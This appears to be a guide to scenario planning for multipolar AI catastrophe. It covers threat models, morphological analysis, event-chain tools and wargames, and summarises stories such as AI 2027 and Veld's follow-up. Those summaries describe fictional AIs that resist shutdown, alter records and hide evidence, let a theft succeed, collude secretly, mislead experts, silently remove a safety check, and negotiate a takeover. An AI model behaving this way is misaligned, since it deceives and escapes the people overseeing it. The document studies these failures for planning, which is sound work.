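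The Production Web has one main driver and stays comfortable until late. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a world that gets worse in many ways at once. The model starts from three assumptions: no single actor dominates, change stays slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and no AI has an unlimited appetite for resources. It then makes three claims:

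- AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, and easier access to biological weapons.
- The harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Bales supports the second claim, which is the distinctive one, mainly by arguing that AI harms can weaken society's ability to deal with other problems. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that paralyses governments. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

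The effects can also feed into each other in a loop. For example, disinformation might disrupt the economy and cost people their jobs, which might make them more receptive to disinformation. If each round does 60% as much damage as the one before, the total is 2.5 times the damage of the first round. At 90% the total is ten times, and at 100% it has no limit. Nobody knows the real figure, and it could fall if people responded well. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that also reduced other harms.

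One possible result is the loss of control that Critch describes, in which groups that refuse to delegate to AI lose to groups that do, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. Bales gives two reasons why even capable systems might then produce bad outcomes. Many of them would compete on behalf of narrow interests and might waste resources on conflicts that leave everyone worse off. They might also pursue easily measured targets, such as national income, at the expense of the well-being those targets are supposed to represent.

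The other two routes to catastrophe are an extreme concentration of power among a few people, companies or states, and an AI takeover that a healthier society could have stopped. A scenario that starts multipolar can therefore end with a single ruler.

Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of AI's benefits. For example, AI might strengthen cyber defences more than attacks, or make governments more capable. The model therefore shows how a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is.

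The polycrisis model exposes a weakness in the hope that powerful states would step in to stop a Production Web. Governments would have to recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out, which they might be unable to do after years of cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation. However, people in a polycrisis would have had plenty of warning, whereas those in a Production Web would enjoy cheap goods until it was too late. Prevention also differs between the two. Slowing a Production Web means easing the competition that drives it, which requires rivals to cooperate, but a single government could act against a polycrisis alone, for example by keeping spare hospital capacity or limiting the concentration of wealth.

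## From uncertain factors to a small set of scenarios

Planners build scenarios from *strategic parameters*, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas's term for uncertain features of the world that change which interventions would work. One example is whether one state is about to pull far ahead of another, which makes a preventive attack tempting. Another is whether AI agents copy one another's work, which lets a way of cheating spread among them. Convergence Analysis explains that setting each parameter to a particular value gives the outline of a scenario. Planners usually then add a story.

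### Choosing the parameters

A good parameter has a large effect on the outcome, can't be predicted with confidence, and is outside the client's control.

An important but fairly certain factor belongs in every scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for example, assumes in all five of its scenarios that the leading models keep improving for the next few years. Uncertain but unimportant factors, such as which company tops a benchmark next spring, only add more combinations.

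Different clients control different factors. A verified agreement between the US and China is mostly outside the control of a mid-sized European government, so it makes a good parameter for that government's scenarios. The US government partly controls whether such an agreement happens, so American planners would do better to leave it out of their scenarios and test it as an intervention. The Government Office for Science left all new British policy out of its scenarios for the same reason.

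The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It cut the list to nine by asking where each parameter sat in a chain of causes. It set aside a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan as "upstream", because it would matter mainly through its effects on chips, the economy and US–Chinese rivalry. It set aside job losses as "downstream", because they largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes. Keeping both a cause and its effect produces many combinations that hardly differ. Planners can still include an upstream event when they write the scenarios, and one of the Centre's finished scenarios includes an invasion of Taiwan.

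The Centre also set thresholds for its parameters. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of every competitor, and a "multilateral AI safety agreement" has to bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Without definitions like these, two people can agree that a scenario has "high cooperation" but imagine quite different worlds.

### One axis or a grid

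The easiest method is to vary one parameter. Convergence Analysis gives two examples. The economist Anton Korinek wrote three scenarios that differ in when artificial general intelligence arrives: in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future ("business as usual"). Anthropic used three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Varying one parameter works if one uncertainty dominates the client's decision. It suits multipolar failures poorly, because a planner who varied only the number of leading actors couldn't distinguish five actors with an enforced treaty from five without one.

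A two-by-two grid combines two parameters, each with two possible values, to produce four scenarios, as in Gahntz's scenarios for the European market. To choose the axes, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) suggests asking which drivers have the most impact, which are most uncertain, and which depend on one another. *Scenarios*, a British government worksheet for facilitators, allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes, following an earlier workshop on the drivers.

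Considering two parameters together can reverse a conclusion drawn from one. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three dates for artificial general intelligence with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty to get nine scenarios. Someone considering only the dates might prefer artificial general intelligence in 20 years rather than five, to allow more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, the earlier date could be better because the benefits would come sooner.

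A grid works poorly when its axes are closely linked, because one or two of its boxes will then describe worlds that can't exist. It also leaves out everything that isn't on an axis. For example, a grid that crosses the leader's margin with the presence of a treaty has obvious boxes for a race and a preventive attack, but nothing in it prompts planners to consider a failure among autonomous AI systems. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide from a network of art and research laboratories, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

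For more than three uncertainties, FoAM suggests drawing several grids. Four uncertainties would need six grids to cover every pair, and none would show what happens when three conditions hold at once.

### A worked example with 24 combinations

*Morphological analysis* deals with more parameters by listing the values of each, striking out combinations that contradict themselves, and choosing scenarios from the rest. Suppose the European government's planner chooses these four:

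- **Leading actors:** two, three to six, or many. An actor counts as leading if no other can impose its will on it.
- **Lead:** short if the first actor is less than six months ahead of the second, and long otherwise.
- **Verified agreement:** present or absent. It limits the training of more powerful AI, and its parties can check that the others are complying.
- **Deployed systems:** supervised if a person approves their important actions, and autonomous if not.

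There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and the planner removes those with conflicting values. "Many actors" conflicts with a long lead, because an actor far ahead of dozens of small rivals could probably overrule most of them, and those rivals would no longer count as leading actors. This removes four combinations. "Many actors" also conflicts with a verified agreement, because inspectors would have to watch dozens of parties and one party's cheating could ruin the agreement. This rules out four combinations, two of which were already removed, so 18 remain.

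The first rule depends heavily on how the planner defines a leading actor. If they counted every group whose AI could cause mass casualties, dozens of those groups might be using models a year behind the best, and the combination would make sense again.

The second rule is a political judgement and easier to dispute. Nearly every country has accepted inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and inspectors of AI might need to watch only the few companies that make advanced chips. Without this rule, 20 combinations would remain. The planner should record the reason for each exclusion so that others can challenge it.

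The next step is to pick four combinations that differ as much as possible and attach a failure mode to each.

| Scenario | Leading actors | Lead | Verified agreement | Systems | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Race | Three to six | Short | No | Supervised | Developers skip tests and release a dangerous model |
| Closing Window | Two | Long | No | Supervised | The weaker state attacks before the gap widens |
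| Crowded Network | Many | Short | No | Autonomous | A fault spreads among AI systems that nobody can stop |
| Quiet Handover | Three to six | Long | Yes | Autonomous | Competition gradually removes human control |

Close Race most resembles the situation in late 2026, with a handful of leaders about a month apart and no treaty. In Quiet Handover, an agreement stops everyone from training stronger models, which freezes the leader's advantage. The others try to catch up by letting their existing AI make more of their decisions, and the leader does the same to stay ahead. Everyone still complies with the agreement, because it doesn't cover how people use AI.

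One way to measure variety is to count the parameters on which each pair of scenarios differs. For example, Close Race and Closing Window differ on two, while Close Race and Quiet Handover differ on three. The total over all six pairs is 16. Any four of the 18 combinations can total at most 17, but reaching 17 would require an agreement in two of the scenarios. That would mean dropping one of the three failures that happen without an agreement, which is too much to lose for one more difference.

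The planner chooses one failure mode for each scenario so that the set covers several, but the parameters allow others. For example, a fault could spread among autonomous systems in Quiet Handover too, and the two states in Closing Window could race. The planner should keep the 14 unused combinations in case a client objects that something is missing.

### How larger exercises reached a handful

The Government Office for Science followed much the same steps in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It identified 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, its use, and global cooperation. Combining two extreme values for each group gave 32 possibilities. Striking out the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The office worked quickly to have material ready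 for a summit that November, and warned that it might have missed some evidence.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates the set. It separates job losses from the use of AI, since a technology can spread widely without replacing many workers. This makes six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Two values for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, and all five scores would give 15,625. The report again has five scenarios, including Augmented Growth, whose themes are entirely new.

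The Centre for Future Generations treated its nine parameters as yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. It ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories. The four exclusions the Centre describes would leave 210 combinations, so the larger proportional reduction came from judging which futures were similar. The project took eight months and drew on 20 outside experts.

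A rule can easily exclude too much. For example, the Centre ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was a treaty. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese, because the Centre counts the American lead as narrow whenever the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, even if the American developer is behind. Read literally, the rule excludes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no treaty exists, and a European government might want to keep one of those futures in its set.

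Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried the method on a far larger scale. They chose 14 parameters with 47 values and counted 15,116,544 combinations. (Their table lists 46 values, which is the number that produces this total.) These were too many to examine one by one, so they surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums. They received 79 surveys rating how likely each value was and 42 rating its impact. They averaged the scores for pairs of values, and an algorithm sorted 1,120 pairs into four clusters, which became four scenarios.

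Averaging the likelihood ratings is a serious weakness. Respondents gave an AI arms race a likelihood of 0.67 and strong international governance 0.43, so a scenario with both would score 0.55. But the chance of both happening can't exceed 0.43, and the two would probably seldom coincide. The ratings for the four possible kinds of race dynamics add up to 216%, so they aren't real probabilities either.

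The clusters therefore group values with similar scores, but those values may not be compatible with each other. The scenarios are also only as good a guide to the future as the expert forecasts they are based on, as Convergence Analysis points out.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield wanted to know in which AI futures EU competition law would still be enforceable. Their five parameters gave 486 combinations. According to Convergence Analysis, they examined the parameters one at a time, except for the type of actors and the relationship between them, which they considered together. This reduces the number of assessments from 486 to 18.

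*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a shorter version of their work, finds that a single dominant developer makes the law easier to enforce, because regulators can more easily prove that it has market power. It also finds that a developer linked to a state makes enforcement harder, because it may claim immunity. If the dominant developer is linked to a state, these effects work against each other, and looking at each parameter alone can't settle which is stronger.

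The table shows how quickly combinations outgrow pairs. A pair here means two values of different parameters, such as "many actors" and "long lead".

| Exercise | Parameters | Combinations | Pairs | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 24 | 30 | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 | 32 | 40 | 5 |
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | 126 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 144 | About 10 |
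| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 981 | 4 |

With four or five parameters, a planner might as well read every combination. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit for doing so at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. Beyond that, checking pairs saves a great deal of work, but it misses contradictions that appear only when three or more values meet. (Kilian and colleagues report more pairs than their 46 values can form, so some pairs probably entered the clustering twice.)

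### Generating chains of events

Morphological analysis produces end states. "Two leading actors, a long lead and no agreement" describes a situation without explaining how anyone got there or whether there was time to. Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, generates chains of events. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst lists the actors, what each of them wants, and the events that can happen. Each event has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow.
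2. A script uses news and economic data to describe the situation on a chosen date.
3. The program searches all chains of events up to a maximum length, called the budget. It rejects any chain that breaks the rules. For example, an actor's move has to serve its aims, answer a move against it, or prepare for a later move that does one of these.
4. It returns one chain for every different ending it can reach.

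Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on conflicts among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end up at war or not, so there are 32,768 conceivable endings. Starting from 1 January 2021, with 65 types of event and a limit of five events, the program could reach eight of them. The search took 8.4 seconds on a laptop.

Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one ending. Three of those wars had happened by 1 January 2026: Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, and Iran against the United States. The other two, Iran against Ukraine and Russia against the United States, had not. None of the other ten pairs had fought each other by that date.

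Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time. But random picking is a weak baseline, because the starting data already classed three pairs as hostile, all involving Iran, and two of those three went to war. Abdelwahed and colleagues also knew what had happened when they designed the program, although they set its thresholds for reading the news using data from before 2021. They present the result as an illustration rather than a standalone test. They also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, which improves the score.

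The chains were less accurate than the endings. In the chain that leads to Russia's invasion, Ukraine first asks Iran for support, but in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. In the simplest chain for Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, whereas it was the United States that did so in June 2025. An organisation that used the set to decide which wars to prepare for would have done well, but one that watched for the specific events in the chains could have missed the warning.

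The budget also limits what the program can find. It reached five endings with four events and 11 with seven. Only the seven-event search found an ending with both the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars, which were under way together in June 2025. Longer chains take more time and memory to search.

Most of the human work goes into describing the world, and the program can't return an event that nobody described. For the conflicts, Abdelwahed and colleagues could use a standard catalogue of political events. Their second case, on shipping, had no such catalogue, so they assembled 17 event types from five sources. They left out moving cargo across Panama by rail, which the shipping company Maersk did during the 2024 drought. Someone planning for AI failures would probably also have to write a list from scratch, with events such as stealing a model's weights or banning chip exports, and could miss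 some events too.

IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor ranks chains of events by estimated likelihood before grouping them into scenarios, which favours familiar futures. Language models can write a scenario in seconds, but Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research that found the models' stories were often inconsistent. That research used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but they still can't guarantee consistency as a program with fixed rules can.

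### Where sets of scenarios go wrong

Parameters are rarely independent, and planners can easily mistake a likely connection for a certain one. In the 2026 British scenarios, greater capability generally comes with wider adoption. Capability and adoption score 1 and 1 in the first scenario, 1 and 3 in the second, 3 and 4 in the third, and 3 and 5 in the fourth. The fifth has the most capable AI, and an arms race speeds its adoption. But the Government Office for Science accepts that very capable AI could go largely unused if access is restricted or if laws and public attitudes discourage its use.

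The 2023 set included a future in which use lagged behind capability, called Unpredictable Advanced AI, with 5 for capability and 2 for use. The new set has no equivalent, so a policy that relies on use keeping up with capability could pass all five tests without anyone noticing the assumption. Keeping one scenario in which use lags behind would solve this.

A set can also contain one scenario that is obviously better than the others. Readers may then treat it as the goal and the rest as warnings, and stop asking what could go wrong in it. Kilian and colleagues describe their mildest scenario, Balancing Act, as "preferable", even though nations turn inward in it and conflicts break out from time to time.

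In 2023, British planners left out any largely benign future because they wanted every scenario to put policies under strain. In 2026, they added a mostly good one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. It has an economic boom and the top score for both security and cooperation, but states struggle to confirm that others are following the shared safety standards, and they increasingly suspect some of cheating. This weakness matters a great deal in a multipolar world. A good future with a flaw like this is more useful than a perfect one or none at all. Quiet Handover serves the same purpose in the worked example, since its treaty holds but people still lose control.

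For multipolar failures, the most damaging fault in a set of scenarios is too little variation in how the actors relate to one another. The five scenarios from 2023 score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation, so none of them can be used to test a policy in a world where states cooperate well. The first four of the 2026 scenarios vary more, scoring 3, 2, 5 and 1. But a single score combines treaties, military rivalry and supply chains, so two blocs preparing for war and six states that ignore one another could both score 2.

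The Centre for Future Generations avoids this by giving four of its nine parameters to relations among the leading actors: how far ahead the front-runner is, how narrow the American lead over China is, whether the two governments are in an all-out contest, and whether a treaty exists. Even so, its arms-race scenario at first ended only in open conflict. Outside experts argued that the rivals might instead settle into a long, wary standoff, and the Centre wrote both endings. A European government would need air defences and chip stockpiles in a conflict, and a way to live between two hostile technology blocs in a standoff.

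## Writing each scenario as a chain of moves

To turn a combination such as Closing Window, in which one of two leading states is well ahead and no verified agreement exists, into a scenario, the planner works out who does what, in what order and why. This takes five steps:

1. **Fix the starting state.** Choose a date and describe everything that later moves depend on. In January, state A is ten months ahead of state B, both have nuclear weapons, and A expects to finish a much stronger model within a year.
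2. **Give each actor aims, information and resources.** B wants to avoid taking orders from A. It knows that A is ahead but not by how much, and it can negotiate, steal, sabotage or attack. The European client wants to prevent a war and can offer inspectors or withhold chip-making machines.
3. **Move one period at a time.** Each actor chooses using only what it knew at the end of the previous period. The planner then works out what the choices produce together. Without this rule, actors tend to react to secrets that only the author knows.
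4. **Record why each actor moves, and what would have changed its mind.** In June, B sabotages the power supply of A's largest data centre, because its leaders expect to have no bargaining power by winter. They would have waited if inspectors had shown them that A's next model was two years away.
5. **Mark the branch points.** These are the moments when a different choice or discovery would lead to a different ending. After the sabotage, A could retaliate or accept inspections. The planner writes both versions or explains why one is missing.

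The fourth step is the most useful for planning because anything that would have changed an actor's mind is a possible intervention. In this case, the possible intervention is an inspection agreement that starts before June.

### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company well ahead of its domestic rivals. Its most capable model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, the company keeps using Agent-4 and people lose control.

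*AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and its authors' earlier forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team had learned from more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The team offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

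The year in the title was the one the team thought most likely for superhuman AI, but the team's median forecasts were later because the possible dates extend much further after it than before it. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI programmer, for example, was 2030.

The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the pace in the story. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

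Updating a scenario this way corrects its pace, but it can't fix a prediction of a political move that never happened, such as China merging its AI projects. The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner whose scenario includes a treaty or a pause has to add the delay it would cause.

### Three companies a month apart

Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in January, changes two main things in *AI 2027*. Two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld kept the original dates to make the effects of these changes easier to see. The Chinese company DeepCent starts more than six months behind but soon catches up by stealing an OpenBrain model. The story has 11 periods. The first covers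 four months, but by October 2027 events move so fast that each lasts about two weeks.

**Deployment pressure.** In May and June 2027, executives disagree about whether to release their newest agents or spend longer fixing them. Those who want to beat competitors to customers and investors win. A hospital network then has NeuroMorph's model update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster. It had identified the danger but didn't tell the engineers, and four intensive-care patients die.

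Competition for customers led to the early release. A compulsory testing period for all three companies would have removed the penalty for waiting, but it might not have revealed the fault, because those exact conditions had never come up in training. The hospital could have prevented the deaths more directly by requiring a person to approve the removal of any safety check.

The accident also does some good. Congress requires AI companies to submit their leading models for national security tests, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, though OpenBrain stays at 3%.

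**Theft and a secret alliance.** By September, Agent-4 has goals of its own and expects OpenBrain to find out. It does much of the company's security work, and it uses that position to let the next Chinese theft succeed and hide the evidence. DeepCent's model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It studies the stolen copy of Agent-4 and secretly joins forces with it.

Rivalry between the two countries makes this alliance possible. If no foreign state had wanted the model, Agent-4 would have had to escape with little computing power and no powerful ally. OpenBrain might have noticed the theft if a separate system had kept the company's security records.

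**The rivals merge.** In October a whistleblower leaks a memo from OpenBrain researchers who suspect Agent-4. NeuroMorph and Elaris have already discussed merging to reach superintelligence first, and they decide to do so because of the leak. Their cooperation has also helped safety, since Elaris used NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal workings to train its own model, Elara-3.

But the merger reduces three American leaders to two. In November the president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which leaves one. This works out well because Elara-3 is aligned. If it hadn't been, the government would have given most of its resources to a misaligned model and had no strong rival model to check it with. Keeping a smaller independent developer running would have reduced that risk, but it would have slowed development somewhat.

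**The two models test each other.** Before that transfer, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to assess each other's alignment. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out everything odd Elara-3 has ever done. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

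The decision is right, but the ambiguous evidence causes harm abroad. Chinese experts use Deep-1 to interpret the published results, and it steers them towards the view that Washington shut down Agent-4 because it refused to serve American ambitions. Records that Agent-4 couldn't alter would have made the evidence clearer. China would also have needed a way to check that evidence without Deep-1.

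**The appeal to other states.** DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but the model has already escaped. In November, Agent-4 makes its own weights public and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It argues that the United States will soon dominate their countries and that only Agent-4 can help them keep up.

Washington threatens sanctions and makes a counter-offer. Countries that let American inspectors check their large data centres can share 15% of the United States' AI computing power and use Elara-3. Close allies also get votes on a few major decisions. More than a dozen states, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4.

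These states fear dependence on the United States, and the offer does little to reassure them because it doesn't guarantee access to later, stronger models. A binding guarantee, made before Agent-4 contacted anyone, might have won over some of them. A scenario that included only Washington, Beijing and the companies would have left out this turn.

Agent-4 and DeepCent's improved model, now called Deep-2, gain influence over several countries' weapons and estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10%. They expect that chance to fall as Elara-3 improves. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

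The two misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a settlement in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. Other governments hear only about a public arms control treaty.

Neither side can trust the other to keep this bargain, since Elara-3 may soon be strong enough to break it. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and the three AIs solve it in two stages. First, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, which stops the balance of power from shifting. Then the AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

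The bargain holds. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which discover too late that their AI advisers have betrayed them. A US-led world government takes over, and people settle their quarter of space. The scenario, which began with four rival companies, ends with a single government and one AI enforcing the division of the universe.

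The final split depends heavily on Elara-3's preferences. Suppose it also puts the other side's chance of winning at 10%, expects to get everything if it wins, and values space in proportion to its size. Fighting is then worth 90% of space, minus the damage. Elara-3 should accept 25% only if it considers the war at least as bad as losing another 65% of space. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and prefers a smaller, certain share to a gamble. If Elara-3 had been less cautious, the AIs might have agreed on a different split or gone to war.

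Kokotajlo thinks the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty is a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both.

Humanity's survival in this story doesn't show that three leading companies are safer than one, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and AI more persuasive. Veld gave little weight to the possibility that closer competition would reduce safety further, since OpenBrain already devoted only 3% of its computing power to safety in *AI 2027*. The story therefore leaves out most of the danger that models of AI races describe.

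### One long path or several short ones

A single path can show how a hospital accident in June affects a treaty in December, but it covers only one future. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* cover more futures in less detail. Each begins with a list of assumptions, continues in dated periods from mid-2025, and splits into two endings.

In Arms Race, the scenario closest to Closing Window, China fears that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029. In July 2028 it proposes a pause in military AI and links the offer to its actions around Taiwan. Washington refuses because it can't verify China's compliance. A month later, Chinese troops land on Taiwan in one ending, and Chinese ships surround the island in the other, leading to an uneasy truce. Reliable verification might have prevented both crises.

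That branch depends on a government's choice, but others depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In Plateau, a huge training run either disappoints or succeeds. In Take-off, the AI systems that run most organisations either really serve people or have only pretended to. Planners should label the two kinds of branch differently, because diplomacy might change China's choice but can't change whether an AI is already deceiving its developers. Where a branch depends on whether an AI is deceptive, the client can pay for research that would reveal the answer sooner, or prepare for both possibilities.

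The second ending of *Take-off* closely resembles Veld's. Misaligned AIs with different goals avoid fighting one another and build a joint successor, called Descendent, to carry out their compromise. The resemblance is weak evidence that such a deal is likely, because the writers didn't work independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, and one of the Centre's authors gave Veld feedback. Veld also took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

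In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota use a still shorter form, making each scenario a snapshot of 2030 that is a page or two long. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which held a one-day workshop with the Canadian government for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Three variables (AI capability, how well people can control it, and the number of leading actors) gave 30 combinations, and they chose five to develop into scenarios.

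Their multipolar snapshot, Hypercompetition, has two versions. In one, five companies control superintelligent AIs of similar strength, and in the other, the American and Chinese governments have one each. They briefly attribute this outcome to several actors having the necessary chips and talent, thieves copying the leaders' models, and nobody feeling safe enough to strike first. They warn that war is most likely early on, before the rivals reach a stable balance.

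A snapshot suits a workshop because people can read it in minutes and work out the moves themselves. But it has no sequence of events, so it can't show a client when a measure would stop working. In Veld's story, an American offer to other states would have faced no competition in October, but by mid-November it has to compete with an offer from Agent-4. A planner with limited time could write all four of the European government's scenarios as snapshots, then expand the one or two in which timing matters most into chains of moves.

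### Showing which details matter

A long story contains hundreds of details, and readers can't tell which ones the author would defend. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. One remedy is to take each important detail, change it, and write down whether the ending survives. For Veld's scenario, the results might look like this:

| Detail | If it were different |
|---|---|
| The first deaths occur in a hospital | Another accident would do, if it caused as much public anger |
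| Nobody detects the theft of Agent-4 | Washington could warn Beijing, and Agent-4 might lose its first ally |
| Elara-3 is aligned | Nobody at the final talks would represent people |
| Iran attacks first | Another state that uses Agent-4 could take its place |
| The AIs' bargain holds | Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover, and a world war would follow |

The first row shows why it helps to state the condition as well as the event. One reader of Veld doubted that the public would care about four deaths and guessed that it would take about 10,000. To answer that objection, the author has to explain why this accident would change policy, for instance because people are already angry about losing their jobs to AI. Moving the accident to another industry wouldn't answer it.

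Confidence also varies within a scenario. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because it considers this the last period in *AI 2027* that comes close to a robust prediction. After that, governments begin to consider extreme moves. A planner can mark the date in any scenario after which its predictions become less reliable, and roughly estimate the probability of each major move, assuming that everything before it has happened.

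Authors should also admit when they include something for convenience. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say in their notes that reliable human control of superintelligence by 2030 looks highly unrealistic, but they include it because some companies and governments are counting on it. Veld notes, as a technical weak point, that inspectors may not be able to recognise Agent-4 reliably on other countries' computers, in which case they would need much more intrusive checks. Veld also considers both the success and the collapse of the final bargain plausible, and chose success largely because it was easier to model. Without that note, readers could easily assume that Veld thought success was more likely.

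## Playing the scenarios with people and with AI models

An author who writes both sides of Closing Window knows every secret in it, so state B can never surprise them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that even the most imaginative person can't list the things that would never occur to them. A *tabletop exercise* can help with this. It is a structured game in which people play the actors and a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. The person playing B wants B to succeed and doesn't know what A is planning, so they may try something the author missed, such as offering A's European allies a separate deal. Tabletop exercises are especially useful for multipolar failures because each actor's best move depends on what the others do.

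### How to run an exercise

The European government's planner could play Closing Window in an afternoon with about a dozen people. Teams of two or three would play A's government, A's leading developer, B's government and the client, and one more person would play A's most advanced AI. Each team would get a page with its aims, resources and what it knows. Teammates would have to argue for their choices aloud, so a notetaker could record their reasons.

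Each turn might cover three months. All teams write down their moves before the facilitator reveals any of them. Limiting the number of moves also helps. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about AI races in which each team gets two policy moves a turn and has to neglect everything else. Teams can also give the facilitator secret moves, which the other teams learn about only if their spies or inspectors could have discovered them.

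The facilitator then works out what the moves lead to, which wargamers call adjudication. Some facilitators use their judgement, and others set odds and roll dice. Suppose B sabotages the power supply of A's largest data centre. The facilitator might rule that the sabotage works on a roll of three or more on a six-sided die, and that A identifies the culprit on a second roll of five or more. A then has a 44% chance of losing the data centre without knowing who did it. The facilitator should announce these odds before rolling so that players can object, and should record them because another facilitator might have chosen different ones.

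The exercise ends with a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals the secret moves and asks each team what it had expected and what would have changed its mind. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the debrief as essential, because the value of a wargame lies in how and why players decide as well as in what they do.

One game is rarely enough. If one group in ten would choose a particular move, the planner has a 34% chance of seeing it in four games and a 99% chance in 43.

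### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-play, and its designers gave it a fixed structure in 2019. Four teams play two states and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn covers two years. Teams make policy moves and divide their research effort among projects on a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game also tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

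Between September 2020 and July 2024, three of the designers facilitated 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

To collect what they had learned, the three facilitators separately listed answers to three questions, with help from notes on past games. A fourth researcher, who hadn't run any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers into themes. The results are therefore the recollections of experienced observers. They contain few counts, and "often" may mean different things in different places.

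Often, several teams reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn. The game then tests each AI's safety separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

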